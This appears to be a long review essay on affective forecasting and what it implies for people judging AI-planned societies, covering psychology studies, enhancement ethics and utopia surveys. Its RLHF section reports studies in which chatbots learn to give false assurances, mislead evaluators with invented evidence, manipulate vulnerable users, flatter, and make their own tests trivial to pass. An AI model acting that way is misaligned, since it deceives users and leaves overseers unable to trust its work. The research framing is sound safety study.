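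A fair test would compare a model's forecasts with what people later report, with their own forecasts, and with a surrogate's report. The events would have to be recent, because a model could otherwise answer from the published results of older studies. Good results on dates and exams would not show how well the model predicts life in an untried society, because its training text contains reports only on parts of such a society. If the same AI system writes a plan and forecasts how much people will like it, reviewers would also need an independent check on the forecast, because Walsh and Ayton's respondents adjusted their expectations even to a made-up number.

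## Chatbot advice rated before and after the outcome

In most of the studies so far, nobody tried to exploit people's forecasting errors. An AI system trained on people's ratings can learn to exploit them, because advice that makes people expect too much may get a higher rating than honest advice.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people rate advice before they know how it turned out. The title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, an alternative in which evaluators see a simulated outcome first.

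### What the evaluator expects and what follows

Someone who rates advice right after a conversation has to guess how useful it will be. Liang and colleagues call this guess the foresight value, which is the average benefit of acting on the advice, weighted by the probabilities the evaluator believes after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value is the average benefit of the same action, weighted by probabilities from a model of the world that does not depend on the conversation.

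Suppose a customer needs a TV with 8K resolution, and there is a 30 percent chance that the cheapest one has it. A suitable TV is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and going home without a TV 0. (The numbers are invented.)

| Chatbot's answer | Her belief that it has 8K | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It probably doesn't | 30% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| It does | 90% | Buys | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

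Training favors the false claim if it uses the foresight value and the honest answer if it uses the hindsight value. Nobody has to intend the deception, because training reinforces whichever kind of answer got the higher rating.

### Two versions of a shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop in which each customer had one essential requirement and a choice of three products. The chatbot had a list of the products' features, some marked as unspecified. The customer could see at most the prices.

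During training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop with the better service. For one version of the chatbot, it picked the shop immediately after the conversations, while for the other it first learned whether the product it had bought met the customer's requirement.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios. In every scenario, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained with hindsight. They could ask about prices and the feature they needed, and they read answers the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose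 whether to keep or return the product.

The researchers also calculated a "true utility" for each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If two TVs had the required 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the other scored 0.77.

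| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly equal first ratings, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either one. Yet people advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had chosen, whereas the other group's did.

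Each chatbot's answers were written in advance, so the comparison depends on ten sets of answers per chatbot, however many people read them. But the hindsight-trained chatbot consistently did better across the scenarios, and simulated tests on restaurants and online courses gave similar results. The training also affected answers unrelated to shopping. On one test of whether a model makes things up when answering questions, accuracy was 0.41 before training, 0.38 after training on immediate ratings and 0.52 after training with hindsight.

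*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, counted how often the chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When the list left the feature unspecified, false assurances rose from 20.9 percent before training on immediate ratings to 84.5 percent after it. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, they rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The probabilities that the chatbot assigned to its claims, measured separately, had not deteriorated in the same way, but it had mostly stopped reporting them.

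### Wrong about the product, not about the feeling

The shoppers were wrong about what they were buying. If they had known the TV lacked 8K resolution, they would probably have predicted their disappointment quite well. Their mistake was different from that of the healthy people who read a description of dialysis and still misjudged how patients feel.

Simulated outcomes may do less to correct that kind of mistake. A reviewer who reads that people in an AI-planned world live in shared houses still has to imagine how they feel about it. The simulation could also describe their feelings, but she might discount the description, as Walsh and Ayton's students discounted patients' average happiness.

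Participants in the shopping study only learned a fact about an imagined TV purchase, which is much less than living with a real one. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and far weaker than current ones.

Because the training feedback came from a language model, Liang and colleagues checked it against the judgments of 30 people, who compared two shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. A judge that agrees with the majority only 74 percent of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in 20 attempts, so the ten matches are limited evidence of close agreement. The comparison seems to have covered only preferences before the outcome was known.

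Hindsight didn't remove every incentive to mislead. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and a check on that product alone would have confirmed that it met the requirement. The purchase scores 0.81 on the study's own measure, a good result but not the best available. Similarly, a society's inhabitants might be content without knowing that a better plan existed, and a planner trained on their contentment would have little reason to mention it.

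### Learning evaluators' habits

Despite these limits, the result matters for reviewers because training can reinforce plans that exploit any kind of mistake, as long as the mistake is predictable and raises approval.

Suppose a plan's approval rating is its true value plus the error that reviewers share. If value and error vary independently across plans, each following a bell curve, and a planner picks the plan with the highest approval, then on average

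share of the winner's lead that is error = σ²(error) / (σ²(value) + σ²(error))

where σ is the standard deviation across plans. With a σ of 10 for value and 5 for error, the share is 25 / 125, or 20 percent. The best-rated of 1,000 plans would then score about 36 points above average, of which 29 would be real and 7 would be error, even though reviewers judge the average plan correctly.

So selecting for approval can still produce much better plans, but it goes badly when error is easier to increase than value. The shopping assistant could not improve the products, only what customers believed about them, which may be why its advice was worse than none. A planner can improve its plans, but it can probably improve their descriptions more easily.

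Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found similar effects with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Students who checked computer programs usually ran only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This training raised the students' approval rate for the model's programs by 14.3 percentage points, but hardly increased the share that were correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent.

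In the same study, other evaluators judged answers about long passages of text. On questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, these evaluators accepted 41 percent of the original model's answers and 65 percent of the trained model's, which cited selective or invented evidence. They had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. Reviewers with months to study a plan should catch more errors, although a plan for a society would contain far more to check.

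A planner could also exploit errors that only a few people make. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and gave such encouragement only to them. Tests on typical users would have missed this. A planner that wrote a separate summary for each reviewer could similarly include in each one whatever that reviewer was most likely to overrate.

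People may also approve of advice because it flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality than the others. They were also more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. Nobody asked them later whether they regretted it, so the study doesn't show how far their ratings would have fallen in hindsight.

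### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A simulated outcome is also a forecast. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do less harm than errors in an evaluator's forecast, because the chatbot's words can't influence the simulation's errors. As evidence, they report a test in which the small model being trained also simulated the outcomes. True utility was 0.12 in that test, 0.18 when the larger model simulated the outcomes, and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

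But these outcomes were easy to simulate, because they depended on whether a product on a list had a certain feature. A simulation of a society could be wrong in many more ways, and a planner could exploit those errors without influencing the simulator. If the simulator underestimates loneliness, for example, plans that isolate people will look better than they are, and training will favor them. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), which reviews AI recommendation systems, warns that systems trained in simulation can overfit to the simulator's quirks, and that small errors in how simulated users respond can build up into misleading conclusions about long-term welfare.

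Simulated people can also behave unlike real ones. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students who held a particular misconception. The models reacted almost the same way whether or not the feedback addressed that misconception, and they tended to drop it and solve the problem from scratch. If simulated citizens adjusted this readily, almost any reform would look easy to adjust to.

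Warning reviewers about a simulator's flaws may not be enough. *SIRIS* (2026) tested thirteen language models on design decisions for computer systems, using simulators with known limitations. Even models that identified a limitation sometimes made the wrong choice. Human reviewers might do better, but they would also have to work out whether a flaw changes the decision.

One alternative is to wait for real outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to forecast events that have since been resolved, while hiding everything that became known after the forecast date. This avoids the simulator, but it needs events that have already happened. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) objects that feedback based only on results doesn't show whether anyone could have anticipated them, so good advice followed by bad luck counts as bad advice.

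It may also be hard to tell from real outcomes which advice was better. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom who had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. About 75 percent of those who discussed their health, career or relationships later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being had not improved more than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. If a whole conversation about someone's problems has no measurable effect on later well-being, a developer could hardly use well-being to tell which of two similar answers was better.

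Ratings given after acting can still mislead if users give them before the harm appears. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the advice after acting. Because the harmful choice felt good at first, the chatbot learned to play down its risks. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as evaluators see more of the outcome, provided they judge what they see reasonably well. How much they need to see depends on how much weight the future gets. If each year gets 95 percent of the weight of the year before, an evaluator who has seen the first *n* years of a lasting change has yet to see 0.95ⁿ of its total weight, which is 77 percent after five years and 13 percent after forty.

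Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding an AI system for each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, and never for what happens afterwards. They worry that a system rewarded for outcomes will learn to tamper with how people measure them. In one of their experiments, a model that wrote tests for its own programs learned to make the tests trivial to pass. Under their method, it wrote useful tests and better programs.

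The two proposals guard against different dangers. A planner rewarded for inhabitants' later satisfaction could learn to lower their expectations or control what they hear about other societies. Farquhar and colleagues' method would remove that incentive, but it relies entirely on the overseer's foresight, and foresight failed in the shop. They acknowledge that a system trained this way still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results.

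## What the cases share and what they predict for reviewers of AI-planned worlds

An overseer who must approve each step of a plan in advance can rely only on her foresight. Several errors can distort it, some making the future look better than it will be and others making it look worse.

| Error | Usual effect on forecasts | Whose feelings people predicted | Time span | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
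| Misconstrual: imagining the wrong event | Either direction | Their own | Minutes | Good, but from a few staged scenes |
| Immune neglect: overlooking one's own coping | Losses look worse | Mostly their own | Minutes to years | Fair; the best experiment had 78 women |
| Focalism: forgetting the rest of life | One event or feature looks too important | Their own and others' | Days to weeks | Fair; misread questions may explain part of the error |
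| Overlooking adaptation to illness | Lasting conditions look worse | Their own and others' | Years | Good for dialysis, but some conditions do lasting harm |
| Empathy gap and projection bias | Unfelt hardship looks milder, and present wants look permanent | Their own and others' | Up to a week for hunger and pain, ten years for values | Good for hunger, weak for values |
| Distinction bias and the isolation effect | Small differences between options look larger | Their own and others' | Minutes to a year | Mixed; a replication confirmed one of two studies |
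| Forgetting relative standing | Gains that everyone shares look larger | Not tested | Years | Weak; comparison affects happiness, but a direct test of forecasts is missing |
| Shared optimism in East Germany | A new society looks better | Their own | Five years | Good evidence of the error, none that isolates its cause |
| Dread of unfamiliar company | Talking to strangers or chatbots looks less pleasant | Their own | Minutes to a week | Fair; it varied between cities and experiments |

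The rows overlap, so they aren't nine independent findings. The Harvard housing forecasts, for example, could be classed under either focalism or the isolation effect, and immune neglect is one reason people overlook adaptation.

A reviewer who had learned only that people exaggerate their future feelings might tone down all her forecasts. That would improve her forecasts about losses, and probably about raises that everyone gets, but it would worsen her forecasts about hunger and cold, because comfortable people already underestimate how bad both feel.

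In research cited by Tooming and Miyazono (2023) in *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, people also underestimated the pain of being ostracized or shamed. The Happier Lives Institute describes "future anhedonia", the belief that a feeling will be weaker in the future than it would be now. For example, people expect a cash prize to feel better today than the same prize would later. They also tend to underestimate their feelings about events that seem minor and far away. A reviewer could therefore overrate a change that begins in twenty years because they are concentrating on it, or underrate it because it is distant.

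Predicting other people's feelings may add to the error. According to the Happier Lives Institute, people overlook others' ability to recover even more than they overlook their own, especially if the others are unlike them. In one experiment, people predicted how unhappy a sports fan would be after a defeat. Those who knew which team the fan supported predicted about twice as much unhappiness as those who didn't. A reviewer would know the inhabitants of an AI-planned world mainly by labels such as "people without jobs".

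### When exaggeration changes the ranking

An exaggerated forecast does no harm in a vote if the best plan still looks best. Suppose that the value of a world is the sum of a conspicuous part, *c*, which catches a reviewer's attention when she reads the plan, and a background part, *b*, such as sleep and friendships. If she exaggerates everything by the same factor, *k*, then

forecast = k × (c + b)

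If she exaggerates only the conspicuous part, then

forecast = k × c + b

The table uses invented values and a *k* of 3.

| World | Conspicuous part | Background part | True value | Forecast, everything tripled | Forecast, only conspicuous part tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Tripling everything keeps A ahead. It also keeps good worlds above zero and bad ones below, because multiplying by a positive number changes neither order nor sign. Tripling only the conspicuous part puts B ahead. The order changes as soon as *k* is greater than

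(b of A − b of B) / (c of B − c of A) = (4 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 1.5

so this reviewer would choose the worse world even if she exaggerated the conspicuous part by only 60 percent. A good world can also look bad. If the conspicuous part is −2 and the background part is 5, the world is worth 3, but the forecast is −6 + 5 = −1.

The experiments suggest that people exaggerate some things more than others. The next table shows the difference people expected between two situations, divided by the difference researchers measured.

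| Comparison | Expected difference | Measured difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable or undesirable Harvard house | 2.53 | 0.08 | 32 |
| Healthy life or dialysis | 1.05 | 0.13 | 8 |
| Tenure or no tenure, first five years | 2.48 | 0.53 | 5 |
| Reading ten positive or ten negative words | 2.03 | 2.07 | 1 |
| Talking on a London train or sitting alone | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

The highest ratios are unstable because their denominators are close to zero. If the true difference between the houses was 0.3 points, the first ratio would be about 8. The tenure and dialysis rows also compare different groups of people. Even so, the ratios vary far too much for a single factor to describe them, and a reviewer weighing housing, health and company against each other would probably give some of them several times too much weight.

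Underestimates can also change the result. Suppose a plan offers a visible benefit worth 1 and imposes a hardship worth −4, for a total of −3. A reviewer who triples the benefit and counts only 60 percent of the hardship gets 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 and approves the plan.

Tooming and Miyazono give an example where the difference between the two formulas matters. Timo is choosing between a vacation in Paris, which he expects to be exciting, and one in Tallinn, where he used to live and expects to be bored. They say he may exaggerate both feelings and so choose Paris when Tallinn would have been better. But if only excitement and boredom mattered, exaggerating them would just widen a gap that already favored Paris. Timo goes wrong only if something else also matters, such as old friends in Tallinn, and he exaggerates it less or overlooks it. Suppose Paris is worth 2, and Tallinn is worth −1 for boredom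 plus 4 for friends, for a total of 3. If he doubles the excitement and the boredom but gives the friends their true value, he values Paris at 4 and Tallinn at 2.

### A world without paid work

Suppose an AI planner proposes a world in which nobody works for pay, most people stay healthy until about 150, and a typical household has a dozen members. A reviewer could make any of the following mistakes.

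| What the reviewer does | Likely error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures an unemployed person today | Too gloomy | Evidence that joblessness hurts less where it is common; analogy for a society where nobody has a job |
| Pictures having free time while her friends work | Too optimistic | Analogy with income |
| Reads the plan after an exhausting week | Too optimistic about idleness | Analogy with hunger |
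| Imagines losing her career and never getting over it | Too gloomy | Evidence from tenure, but long unemployment often does lasting harm |
| Expects great age to be miserable | Too gloomy | Evidence for ordinary old age; analogy beyond it |
| Assumes that people of 130 will want what she wants | Unclear | Weak evidence, covering about ten years |
| Imagines the wrong housemates | Either direction | Analogy with the job interview and the train |
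| Expects to get used to the noise | Too optimistic | Evidence about noise |
| Compares this plan with one offering slightly larger rooms | Too much weight on room size | Evidence from student housing and short experiments |

The evidence on work is the most extensive but the hardest to apply, because the unemployed people in those studies lived among people with jobs. Joblessness may hurt less when everyone shares it, but people could still miss the company and the reason to get up that a job gives them.

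The best evidence on long lives comes from people of ordinary age. The Happier Lives Institute cites research in which reported happiness rose with age, although people had predicted that it would fall. A reviewer who rejects long lives because she dreads being 80 is therefore probably making a mistake. But there are no data on how happy people are at 130, when they may have lost several spouses. The German widows and widowers recovered better than they had expected, but that doesn't show that people can keep recovering from repeated bereavements.

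Shared households are the easiest feature to misconstrue. One reviewer may remember long dinners with friends, and another a housemate who never washed the dishes. Both may overlook how painful it would be if the other eleven people in the household stopped speaking to them, since people underestimate how much ostracism hurts. The Harvard students cared more about the people they lived with than about the building, but they kept their roommates, which the plan might not allow.

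The three features would also affect each other. If nobody leaves for work, a dozen people are at home together all day. Separate reports from retired people and members of communes would not describe this combination.

### How far the evidence reaches

Research on affective forecasting began with people psychologists could easily recruit. Wilson and Gilbert list students, professors, sports fans, dieters, vacationers, people afraid of snakes and people taking medical tests. Later studies of German households, Dutch office workers and American car buyers make the reliance on students less of a problem, except for distinction bias and immune neglect. Older reviewers might do better than students, because the Happier Lives Institute reports that older adults generally predict their own feelings more accurately.

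The short time span is a more serious limit. In the American survey that asked people to predict their life satisfaction, researchers could check the predictions after about nine years, but a plan for a society might run for forty. Most of the studies also concern a single event or condition. In East Germany, where nearly everything changed, people were too optimistic, although studies of illness might have led one to expect them to be too pessimistic.

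Some of these errors should carry over to an AI-planned world more reliably than others. A reviewer would be an ordinary person of today, reading in a warm room, perhaps with two plans side by side. The empathy gap and distinction bias come from her own situation, so they don't depend on what the inhabitants are like. Neglecting adaptation and social comparison matters only if the inhabitants still get used to things and compare themselves with their neighbors. Focalism may matter less for a plan that changes most of the inhabitants' day.

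The best argument for applying the research to AI-planned worlds is that people tend to misjudge whether something will feel good or bad when it is unfamiliar. The healthy people who expected bad moods on dialysis had never been on it, and the taxi passengers who expected a conversation to be unpleasant seldom had one. Reviewers also can't know anyone living in a world that doesn't exist yet, and knowing someone in a situation may help people judge what it's like. The Happier Lives Institute reports that people who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics are in a good mood 32 percent of the time, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 53 percent.

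However, these are only a few cases, and researchers may have picked them because they expected a surprising result. People who had rarely or never used an AI companion still predicted correctly that one would make them feel less lonely. Christophe and Hansenne found that having been through an event many times did not improve forecasts. Lack of experience seems to make an error of sign possible, but there is no good estimate of how often one occurs.

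### Whether judging by values avoids the problem

Tooming and Miyazono argue that people need to predict their feelings even to know what they value. If they are right, mistakes about feelings can also mislead a reviewer who judges societies by freedom or justice.

Tooming and Miyazono give the example of Katherine, who wonders whether she values having another child. She notices how she feels when she puts away her son's baby clothes or hears that a friend is pregnant, and concludes that she does. After the birth, she is disappointed and torn. They think this is evidence that she never really valued having another child, because valuing something includes being disposed to feel certain ways about it. To know in advance, she would have had to predict her feelings correctly, which people often fail to do. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who says she values freedom more than comfort may be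 wrong about herself.

Craciun (2024), in *What is the role of affective forecasting in knowing what we value?*, accepts that valuing involves feelings but denies that people must predict their feelings to know what they value. She thinks they need a correct theory of what valuing is, and that wrong theories better explain why this knowledge is hard to get. She also describes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's rival view that valuing something means seeing reasons to act and feel in certain ways towards it. On that view, Katherine's feelings aren't part of valuing, though they might be evidence of it.

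Katherine's disappointment is weaker evidence than Tooming and Miyazono suggest, because she could be exhausted, or her values could have changed since the birth. A reviewer also has evidence from the present, such as whether she gets angry when officials silence someone she dislikes. And she doesn't need to know anything about her own feelings to read in the plan whether its inhabitants may vote.

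### Arguments about enhanced humans

Philosophers have used this research, or reasoned about the same problem, in debating human enhancement, the use of technology to give people abilities or lifespans beyond the normal range. They disagree about which way people's judgments err.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord ask whether making everyone more intelligent would have good consequences. They describe "radical uncertainty about both prediction and evaluation", because nobody knows what would follow or how good it would be. In a footnote, they mention that people overestimate how long emotional reactions last. Their main concern is status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one.

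One of the studies they cite offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep it, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group, 58.3 percent kept their unreliable service and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one. Some customers may have arranged their lives around the supply they had, which would make keeping it reasonable. But people voting on an AI plan would also have arranged their lives around the status quo.

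Bostrom and Ord propose detecting the bias by asking about a change in the opposite direction. Suppose a reviewer thinks it would be bad if people lived to 150. She should ask whether it would be good if they died at 60. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present lifespan is about the best. She may have a good explanation, such as the disruption a change would cause or the risk of something much worse. If she can't find one, she has reason to suspect her first judgment.

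The test works less well for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in another footnote. The best household size is unlikely to be exactly today's average, but it may well lie somewhere between that average and twelve. A plan that changes work, lifespan and households together also has no obvious opposite. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2020) argues that the test needs modifying and that opponents of enhancement can meet its burden of proof more often than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

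Bostrom and Ord also quote a critic, Søren Holm, who applies the argument about relative standing to the body. He thinks being taller, stronger or cleverer improves someone's social status only until most people share the improvement. Bostrom and Ord find it puzzling that better thinking should be worthless just because everyone has it. A cleverer population might cure more diseases, whereas if everybody grew ten centimeters taller, nobody would see over a crowd any better. So a reviewer has to ask how much of each benefit depends on other people not having it.

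In *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, Stoner (2020) uses forecasting research to argue against radical enhancement. He starts from a short story by Eileen Gunn in which an office worker, Margaret, buys genetic changes that gradually turn her into an insect suited to middle management. She gets what she asked for, but her ambition was a poor fit for her, and the changes make it hard to want anything else. Stoner thinks most people resemble Margaret. He cites the end-of-history illusion, the finding that people expect to change less than they do, as a reason to doubt that anyone's present values are final. At sixteen he would have remade his body and mind for soccer, but he quit before he turned eighteen.

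One objection is that a longer life would leave more time to change one's mind. Stoner replies that people may also outgrow wanting eternal youth. His argument also relies on the 2013 study of the illusion, and later work that followed the same people over time found more mixed results. But the worry about being stuck applies even if people don't underestimate change in general, as long as some of them would later want something else and the plan would stop them from getting it.

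Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, go further and argue that for some enhancements a well-informed choice may be impossible. They build on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes what they care about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Their argument has three premises:

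1. A choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if she has enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can have enough information about a transformative experience before going through it.
3. Some enhancements are, or lead to, transformative experiences.

It follows that people can't rationally choose those enhancements, at least in this personal sense. Forecasting errors are a different problem because better information can correct them. The second premise is also open to doubt. A woman about to go on a speed date didn't know what it would be like, but another woman's rating still helped her predict how much she would enjoy it. Similarly, enhanced people could tell others how satisfied they are without conveying what their lives are like. However, the first person to be enhanced would have no such reports.

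A reviewer is also choosing for others. Lyreskog and McKeown limit their argument to choices that are rational by a person's own values, and allow that an enhancement could be rational for society. A reviewer could therefore accept their argument and still approve a plan because it prevents deaths.

Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, thinks that supporters of radical enhancement underrate what people would lose. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he writes that people care about Jane Austen's novels because of what we learn from them about human beings, so someone whose mind was no longer human might stop caring. *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (2017) extends this to relationships with other people. John Danaher objects that the change could be gradual. If so, nobody might ever notice a loss, but that wouldn't settle Agar's point, which is about what present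 people have reason to value.

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term future, collected descriptions of ideal societies and had several hundred people rate them. None averaged as much as 4 out of 5, he reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*. Single properties did much better. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial and sexual discrimination all scored at least 4.5, according to his *Visualizing Utopia*.

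Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because a description can show only a few ways of living, and alien because they lack so much of what people like about their own lives. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and raise children together. Almost every sentence in a summary of the novel described something that sounded to him like an improvement, yet he imagined fake smiles and "having to be friends with everyone I don't like".

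This fits focalism, since a description leaves out most of ordinary life and readers may not fill it in. But the survey doesn't show that the readers were wrong. The highly rated properties remove things that nearly everyone hates, while whole utopias also include arrangements that people reasonably disagree about. Even the most popular utopia scored below 4, although its description said that everyone "feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled", so readers didn't need to predict how the inhabitants would feel. They may not have believed the description, as Walsh and Ayton's students only partly believed patients' ratings, or they may have cared about something besides happiness.

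Karnofsky concludes that it is better to improve the world step by step than to choose among complete designs. He thinks someone from 300 years ago might be horrified by the present but might accept it after living through every change in order. Small steps would let people compare forecasts with results, but they could also lead people to accept a loss because their wants had changed, as Elster's fox stops wanting the grapes it can't reach.

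One of Karnofsky's utopias lets people choose among several smaller worlds and return to choose again. They can either remember throughout that they are free to leave, or forget it for ten years and then decide. Students in Gilbert and Ebert's study liked a photograph less when they could still exchange it, so the people who forget might be more content. A reviewer would have to decide whether any extra contentment is worth ten years of people not knowing they can leave.

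### Correcting for reviewers' errors

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, face a similar problem when evaluators misunderstand what a system has done. In one example, an evaluator rewards a robot hand because they believe it has grasped a ball, when it is only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling what the evaluator believes, so that the system treats the reward as given for grasping the ball, not for being in front of it.

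The same idea could apply to forecasts. If a planner knew that a reviewer tripled the value of the conspicuous part of each world, it could divide that part by three and recover the true values of 5 for A and 4 for B. But this works only if the planner can separate that part from the rest. A forecast of 10 could describe a world worth 4 (3 × 3 + 1) or a world worth 8 (3 × 1 + 7). *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* likewise finds that, even with a model of the evaluator's beliefs, feedback can leave some ambiguity about what she values.

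The correction also assumes a fixed set of wants to recover. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that people's preferences are neither stable nor independent of the AI systems they deal with. Suppose reviewers discuss shared households with an AI planner for a year and come to like the idea. Their votes alone would not show whether their forecast is now more accurate because they know more, or whether the planner changed what they want.

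*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether developers should correct for such psychological effects. A correction could remove valuable information, and someone could use it to get rid of "inconvenient feedback". If most reviewers rejected the shared households, the planner's developers might blame focalism and cite the Harvard students. But those students' mistake was worrying too much about buildings, so it isn't evidence that the reviewers are wrong to object to having eleven housemates.
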